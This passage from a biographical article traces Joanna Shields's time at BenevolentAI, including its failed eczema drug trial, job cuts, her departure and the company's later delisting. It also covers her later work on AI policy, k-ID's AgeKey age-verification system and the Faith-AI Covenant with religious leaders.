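The trial had two parts, according to its entry in the EU Clinical Trials Register (2023). In the first, 32 patients received a placebo or increasing amounts of the drug, starting with a weak ointment on 10% of the skin for a week. The second part tested whether the drug worked in 91 adults with mild to moderate eczema. Of these, 49 applied a 1% ointment and 42 applied a placebo, twice a day for 28 days. Neither the patients nor the doctors knew who was getting the drug. Eighty patients completed this part.

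BenevolentAI (2023) announced the results on 5 April 2023. The drug met the trial's primary goal of being safe and well tolerated. But it showed no statistically significant improvement over the placebo on either the itch score or the Eczema Area and Severity Index, which combines the extent of the eczema with its visible severity. The announcement led with the safety result, although the company had also made the trial large enough to test for these benefits.

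The company did find a possible effect on the severity index in patients with more widespread eczema. It said the drug seemed to work better the more skin was affected, and it expected a significant benefit where eczema covered at least 20% of the body. Its p-values ranged from 0.024 to 0.043, under the usual threshold of 0.05.

This is weak evidence. The company called the analysis "initial" and did not say how many patients had eczema that widespread, or whether it had planned the comparison before seeing the data. Researchers who divide a small trial in enough ways will often find a group in which the drug seems to work. One analysis also covered only patients who had followed the trial's rules, which can undo the balance that randomisation creates. The subgroup finding could have justified another trial, but in May BenevolentAI stopped investing in the drug.

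### Cuts, the Merck deal and her departure

On 25 May 2023 BenevolentAI announced that it would cut up to 180 jobs, equal to about half of the 363 permanent employees it had reported earlier that year. Fierce Biotech reported that the company expected to save £45 million, with £32 million coming from drug programmes and staff and the rest from facilities. It would also use less laboratory space, pause some programmes and set up a division to sell AI software to other drug companies. A few months before, its annual report had set a target of adding four to six drug programmes during the year.

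The company was spending far more than it earned. BenevolentAI's *Interim results for the six months ended 30 June 2023* (2023) shows revenue of £5.3 million and an operating loss of £40.6 million, after adjustments that reduced the loss. Cash and short-term deposits fell from £130.2 million to £84.3 million in those six months. Most of the revenue growth came from AstraZeneca, which had been using BenevolentAI to find drug targets since 2019 and was taking forward four of the first five targets it had selected.

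On 20 September BenevolentAI announced a second large partnership, with the German company Merck KGaA, to develop drug candidates for three targets in cancer, neurology and immunology. BenevolentAI (2023) valued the deal at "up to $594 million", but Merck would pay only a "low double-digit million dollar" sum on signing. The rest depended on research, development and sales milestones that most drug projects never reach.

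Shields welcomed the deal as chief executive and stepped down the next day. The company said that she was leaving "to pursue other endeavours" and would remain a strategic adviser. Companies House's *Company Overview for BENEVOLENTAI LIMITED (09781806)* records that she ceased to be a director on 21 September 2023. She left five months after the failed trial and four months after the cuts, so a connection is plausible, but the company did not give either as a reason.

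### BenevolentAI after Shields

François Nader, the chairman, ran the company until Joerg Moeller, a former research head at Bayer, took over in January 2024. Investors doubted that BenevolentAI could both serve large drug companies and develop its own drugs, according to Scrip's *Moeller Looks To Prove BenevolentAI's Doubters Wrong*. In April BenevolentAI cut 30% of its remaining staff, closed its American office and gave up the plan, which Shields had announced a year earlier, to launch software products.

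That month Mulvany, who had left the company around the time of the listing but kept a large stake, forced out Nader and three other directors, BusinessCloud reported. He returned to the board in May and replaced Moeller in October, becoming executive chairman. In December he announced more job cuts and said the company would return to selling technology and hand its drugs to partners at an earlier stage.

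He also took BenevolentAI off the stock market. The board argued that the costs of a listing outweighed its benefits (BenevolentAI, 2025). On 12 March 2025 shareholders voted by more than 95% to merge the company into Osaka Holdings, an empty Luxembourg company that then took the BenevolentAI name (BenevolentAI, *Result of Extraordinary General Meeting and Delisting from Euronext Amsterdam*, 2025). The shares left the exchange the next day. Shareholders kept their stakes but could no longer sell them on a public market.

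BenevolentAI's main British company was still active in January 2026, according to Endole's *Benevolentai Limited*, a summary of official filings, which listed Mulvany as a person with significant control. The accounts for 2024 show revenue of £5.2 million, 221 employees and £19.5 million in cash. BEN-8744, a drug for ulcerative colitis, had entered its first human trial a month before Shields left. The company says it was ready for a Phase II trial by the end of 2024. None of the drugs that BenevolentAI designed has reached the market.

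### Her share of the credit and the blame

As chief executive, Shields could at most give the scientists money and time and promote what they found. She did not discover baricitinib's new use or design BEN-2293. Roughly 70% of drugs that enter Phase II fail there, so one failed trial does not show that she managed the company badly.

She bears more responsibility for what BenevolentAI promised. When the company listed, it said its technology could deliver drugs "with a higher probability of clinical success" than traditional methods. None of the drugs it had designed had then completed a Phase II trial, and the first to do so failed. The company had little evidence for its claim, although a single failure doesn't disprove it.

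BenevolentAI had decided to develop drugs in-house before Shields joined. It had bought Proximagen, a Cambridge drug developer, so that it could take a drug from discovery to late clinical trials. Mulvany, who had founded Proximagen and was running BenevolentAI at the time of the purchase, later criticised the direction management had taken. Shields expanded the strategy and raised money from the public markets to pay for it.

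The share price also fell partly because investors turned against young biotechnology companies soon after 2021, including those that used AI. Exscientia, a British rival, listed in New York in October 2021 at a valuation of more than $2.5 billion and agreed in August 2024 to sell itself for $688 million. BenevolentAI's value fell further, and Shields and her board had real control over the rate of spending that forced it to halve its staff.

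### Work on AI policy

While she ran BenevolentAI, Shields also joined two bodies concerned with how governments should handle AI. She was a commissioner on one of them, the Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance, which the Oxford Internet Institute at the University of Oxford set up in 2020 to advise governments on using AI in public services. Its early recommendations were largely practical, such as making sure that officials understand the systems they buy and that someone remains accountable for how those systems work.

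The Global Partnership on AI was a larger, intergovernmental project. Canada and France led its creation, and it began in June 2020 with 15 members, including Britain, the United States and the European Union. Its experts worked in groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Shields co-chaired the partnership's group of experts, though biographies usually call her co-chair of the partnership. Member governments chaired the partnership itself, starting with Canada.

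She drew on her time in government in both roles, and they gave her a say in AI policy while she was running a company with a commercial interest in it, though neither body could make binding rules. In 2024 the Global Partnership merged with the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries that had hosted the partnership's secretariat from the start.

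## AI policy and child-safety ventures since 2023

Since leaving BenevolentAI in September 2023, Shields has worked through her own advisory firm, a foundation linked to Abu Dhabi, an age-check company, and a series of meetings between technology companies and religious leaders. Most accounts of this work come from the organisations themselves or from conferences where she spoke. They are good evidence of her roles and arguments, but almost none measure results.

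### Precognition

Shields is the founder and chief executive of Precognition, a London firm working in AI and emerging technology. It advises governments and companies on AI that puts "safety, human agency and empowerment" first, according to her World Economic Forum biography, *Joanna Shields*. The biography names no clients, investors or finished projects. Private advisory firms don't have to publish this information, so its absence doesn't mean that Precognition does little. But Shields often speaks in public about AI policy, and her audience cannot tell which governments or companies pay for her advice. Precognition's best-documented project is the Faith-AI Covenant, a series of meetings with religious leaders.

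### The Responsible AI Future Foundation

Shields is also executive chair of the Responsible AI Future Foundation, which began in 2025 and aims to build sovereign AI in the Global South, according to *Joanna Shields*, a speaker page from the Munich technology conference DLD. Sovereign AI means AI systems and computing infrastructure that a country controls itself.

The foundation is probably the Responsible AI Foundation, which Microsoft, the Emirati AI company G42 and Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence launched on 9 February 2025 at the United Arab Emirates' embassy in Paris. The names differ by one word, and the year and the focus on the Global South match. But Rose's *Abu Dhabi's G42 and Microsoft launch Responsible AI Foundation* does not mention Shields.

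At the launch, the founders said they would produce guidance on using AI responsibly in energy, finance and health, and employ 15 research professors from the university. The foundation's first employee called the investment "unparalleled", but Rose's report does not give the amount.

In an undated interview for GZERO Media's *Putting "power back into people" with AI*, which Microsoft sponsored, Shields argued that every country should share in the economic opportunities AI creates, and that poorer countries need their own systems to do so. G42's Andrew Jackson had given a more specific reason at the launch, saying that most of these countries and their languages have almost no presence on the internet, from which AI models learn. G42 had already released models for Arabic and Hindi and was preparing one for Kazakh.

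Microsoft and G42 sell AI and computing capacity. If a country's national model runs on a foreign company's machines under that company's terms, the country controls less than the word "sovereign" suggests. The foundation's work could still leave such a country better off, because current models barely handle its language. In her interviews, Shields describes what the foundation hopes to do but does not name a country that has gained its own system through it.

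### k-ID and the OpenAge Initiative

In the same interview, Shields warned that AI was making online harms to children worse. She called for a universal "age signal" that would tell websites whether a user is a child, and she has a role in a company that sells such a signal.

Kieran Donovan, an Australian lawyer, founded k-ID in Singapore in 2023. Its software helps games and social platforms follow each country's rules for young users, and its clients include Discord, Twitch and Hasbro. k-ID is a private, for-profit company backed by Andreessen Horowitz, a large American venture capital firm, according to Biometric Update's *With OpenAge, k-ID presents itself as one big interoperable solution*.

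k-ID launched the OpenAge Initiative on 10 November 2025 to promote a shared system for age assurance, which covers any method of checking or estimating a user's age online. Shields chairs OpenAge's advisory board, which k-ID (2025) called "independent" in its launch statement. But the World Economic Forum lists her as k-ID's "Chief Evangelist", a title that technology companies give to someone who promotes their products in public, and as an adviser to the firm. The Forum's page is undated, so she may not have held both positions at once. If she did, the person leading the board that is meant to hold OpenAge to high standards was also promoting the company behind it. k-ID's statement introduced her only as the board's chair and the founder of WeProtect, which also has a representative on the board.

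By February 2026, Biometric Update was describing OpenAge as a spin-off from k-ID (*OpenAge is on a roll*). Julian Corbett, a k-ID co-founder, was still running OpenAge.

### How an AgeKey works

OpenAge's product is the AgeKey, a reusable digital proof that a user has passed an age check. k-ID acquired it by buying Opale, the French company that invented it. An AgeKey is built on the passkey, a login method that replaces a password with a cryptographic key on the user's phone or computer. The process has four steps, according to k-ID's privacy policy and Age Verification Providers Association's *OpenAge Initiative*, a guide from the industry's trade body:

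1. The user passes a first age check, either on a site that requires one or at AgeKey.org. The check may estimate age from a selfie or use an identity document or credit card.
2. The user chooses to save the result, and their device creates a pair of linked keys. The private key stays on the device or in a password manager. The public key goes to OpenAge's servers with the user's age range, the method and provider of the check, and the time.
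3. A second site asks for proof that the user is over a certain age. It can set conditions, for example by accepting only document checks or only recent ones.
4. The user approves the request with the fingerprint, face scan or passcode that normally unlocks the device. The servers use the public key to confirm that the right private key has responded, and the site receives a yes or no.

k-ID and the trade body both describe the AgeKey as stored on the user's device. That is true of the private key, but the record of the age check is on OpenAge's servers. The design divides the information like this:

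| Party | What it learns | What the design is meant to hide from it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of the first check | The selfie, document or other evidence, and the result | Where the user later uses the AgeKey |
| OpenAge's servers | The public key, age range, method, provider and time | The user's identity and the sites they visit |
| Site that accepts the AgeKey | Whether the user meets its age limit and conditions | The user's identity, who made the first check, and whether the same person has visited before |

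The last row has exceptions. The operator of a site that accepts checks from only one provider will know who made the first check, and any operator will recognise a user who logs in to an account.

### Privacy, control and evasion

The clearest privacy benefit is that fewer companies handle selfies and identity documents. With ordinary checks, a user may have to hand them over again for each new site.

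The main privacy concern, as Biometric Update pointed out, is that every reuse passes through k-ID. k-ID says that each site receives a different identifier, so sites cannot compare records. It also describes the system as "double-blind", meaning that the first provider cannot see where the key goes and the site cannot see where it came from. k-ID says the design follows a framework from Arcom, the French media regulator. The approach is sound in principle, but users still have to trust k-ID to run its servers as it promises. ESRB Privacy Certified, an American certification programme, has evaluated AgeKey only as part of k-ID's system for obtaining parents' consent, which is a narrower question than whether anyone could trace a user across sites.

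Competing age-check companies worry instead that they will lose business if the largest platforms send their repeat checks through k-ID. Biometric Update wrote that few in the industry would recommend "handing the keys to one provider", and noted that the non-profit euCONSENT was already developing a similar token called AgeAware. The trade body told the publication that it wants a non-profit to govern any shared system, with independent audits and clear rules about who is liable for mistakes.

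OpenAge replies that reusable checks are cheap enough for many more sites to adopt, and that it manages only the AgeKey and leaves the first check to partners. This may reassure rival companies, since a larger market could bring them more first checks, but it is less reassuring for users. k-ID says it wants to protect children "without drifting into a checkpoint society", yet cheaper checks will probably lead to more checks, all of which would depend on one company under this plan.

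An AgeKey also repeats any error in the first check, so a 15-year-old who fools a selfie test once can pass on every site that accepts the key. Sites can reduce this risk by requiring stronger methods, but then fewer users will have a key that works. Borrowed devices are harder to deal with. An AgeKey shows only that someone unlocked a device holding an adult's key, and a child who knows a parent's passcode may be able to do that. k-ID's launch statement does not address this problem. Age checks also don't help when a user connects through a virtual private network (VPN) and appears to be in a country where the site doesn't require one.

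### Who uses AgeKeys

k-ID said at the launch that people had already used AgeKeys about five million times, saving more than 100,000 hours. That works out at about 72 seconds per use, which is plausible if the alternative is taking a selfie or scanning a document. But the figures are k-ID's own, they count uses rather than people, and they measure convenience. They don't show how many children the checks kept away from harmful material.

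Most of the first large platforms were due to start in December 2025, in time for new rules in Australia, with Brazil to follow. Biometric Update reported that Politico had found signs on OpenAge's website that Discord, Snap, Quora, Tumblr and Kick were planning to join. By February 2026 OpenAge also had support from Meta and from the identity companies Persona, Incode and Socure. Biometric Update did not report how many people had an AgeKey.

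The idea has unusually broad political appeal. Both the conservative Ethics and Public Policy Center and the Free Speech Coalition, which represents the pornography industry, spoke well of it at an American regulator's hearing on age assurance. AgeKeys are free for users, and sites pay a fraction of a cent per use.

### The Faith-AI Covenant

The Faith-AI Covenant is an attempt to get AI companies and religious leaders to agree on ethical principles for AI. The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva organisation founded in 2018, runs it with Precognition. The alliance works with religious leaders on problems such as extremism, human trafficking and child abuse. Shields co-chairs meetings with its head, Dana Humaid. The press has not reported who pays for the project. The project has close ties to the United Arab Emirates. The country's state news agency has promoted the meetings,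 and its capital, Abu Dhabi, is due to host the final summit.

The first roundtable took place in New York on 30 April 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic sent representatives, as did Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Hindu, Sikh, Buddhist and Baha'i organisations. IBTimes UK's *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable*, a largely promotional account, also lists the Center for Humane Technology, a prominent critic of the technology industry. The meeting followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This encourages frank discussion but prevents outsiders from holding a company to what its representative said.

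The organisers scheduled the second roundtable for Paris on 26 June, according to Paris Guardian's *IAFSC organises meeting tomorrow for 'Faith and AI Compass Covenant' initiative*. The third, in Nairobi on 13 October, brought together African Christian, Muslim and interfaith leaders, academics and technology specialists. They discussed protecting children, the use of AI to spread extremism, and how AI systems represent African languages and values, according to Christian Daily International's *African faith leaders discuss AI safety and ethics at Nairobi roundtable* (2026).

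A fourth meeting was due in Singapore on 4 December, according to Al Bayan's *سنغافورة تستضيف غداً الاجتماع الرابع لمبادرة "ميثاق بوصلة الإيمان والذكاء الاصطناعي"* (2026). The original plan was to visit six more cities after New York during 2026, ending in Abu Dhabi, but by early December the project had reached only three of them, counting Singapore. Reports of the meetings do not mention any agreed principles. Any covenant the participants agree on will be voluntary.

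### Her case for involving faith leaders, and its critics

Shields explained her reasoning to the Associated Press in May 2026, in a story carried by CP24. "Regulation can't keep up with this," she said. Religious leaders, by contrast, have billions of followers and, in her words, "expertise of shepherding people's moral safety". She wants the meetings to produce "a set of norms or principles" that companies will abide by, and thinks this can work because the people building AI "want to do it right — most of them".

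Her argument is strongest where people now ask chatbots for help that clergy already give, such as comfort and moral advice. She discussed this use of AI at DLD's conference in January 2026. A priest or imam who has counselled grieving or suicidal people may notice dangers in a chatbot's answers that an engineer would miss. Such experience is a good reason to consult religious leaders about these uses, but it gives them no special authority on questions such as whether a model is secure.

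Rumman Chowdhury, head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence and a science envoy for AI under President Biden, told the Associated Press that the companies' approach to religion is at best "a distraction" and at worst draws attention away from "things that really matter". She thinks Silicon Valley naively expected to find universal ethical principles, discovered there were none, and is now trying religion to handle the grey areas. Rabbi Diana Gerson, who took part in the New York roundtable, acknowledged that religious communities "see priorities differently".

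One answer to part of this criticism is that groups that disagree about the foundations of ethics can still agree on particular rules, as governments did in joining WeProtect. The Nairobi agenda also included child protection and extremism, which are not distractions. But a wide coalition tends to agree only on what nobody disputes, and AI companies already say they oppose child abuse and terrorism. The Covenant will make a difference only if it commits these companies to things they would not otherwise do.

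Dylan Baker, lead research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected that people in such discussions treat building these systems as "a given" and ask only how to make the result good. Baker wants people to ask first whether to build them at all. Shields does not answer this objection in her remarks to the Associated Press, and the question would be hard to raise within a project that depends on AI companies taking part.

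Brian Boyd, who works with religious groups for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on AI risks, took a middle position. He saw "some aspect of PR" in the companies' interest but also "an earnest questioning" among some of their staff. Anthropic has gone furthest, at least in public. Religious and ethical leaders helped it write the constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave, which shows that faith leaders can contribute to a document a company uses. But Anthropic published the constitution before the first roundtable, so their contribution cannot be credited to the Covenant.

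### Regulation and age checks

Shields's doubts about regulation seem at odds with her work on age checks, because law creates much of the demand for these checks. k-ID timed the main launch of AgeKeys to coincide with new rules in Australia, and sells software that tracks the law in more than 200 jurisdictions.

The two positions are compatible if law works better for some problems than for others. A rule that pornography sites must keep out children is simple and changes little. An AI system's behaviour can change with each new model, so detailed rules about it may soon be out of date. Corbett divides the work similarly, with governments deciding when a site must check ages and OpenAge offering what he considers a responsible way to do it. But these roles overlap somewhat. Politico called OpenAge "a significant bargaining chip" for the technology industry, because lawmakers may base future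 rules on a system that most large companies already use.

Her own experience supports both sides of the argument. Britain took eight years to introduce effective age checks for pornography after its first law on them, which is very slow compared with the pace of AI development. But the change came through law, after ministers, including Shields, had relied heavily on companies' goodwill for years. The Faith-AI Covenant also relies on goodwill, so it will have the least influence over the companies outside her "most of them", which most need rules.

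At the Abu Dhabi Global AI Summit in 2025, she also warned that models trained on social media posts would "further embed" damaging content and strengthen the communities that share it, according to GZERO Media's *Responsible AI for a digital world*. She drew on her time at Facebook, which gave her direct knowledge of social media, but she left years before today's chatbots existed. Her warning is plausible because models learn from their training data, but the amount of harm depends on how companies filter that data and train the model afterwards. The published summary of her remarks does not discuss these steps.

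As a life peer, Shields could also press for new laws in Parliament. The World Economic Forum's biography says that she "champions policies that protect children online" and the ethical development of AI, but it cites no speech, vote or amendment. Readers can check that claim in Hansard and the Lords' voting records, and can look for any paid role at k-ID in the Lords' register of interests. Her documented work on these subjects since 2023 has been with companies, foundations and conferences.
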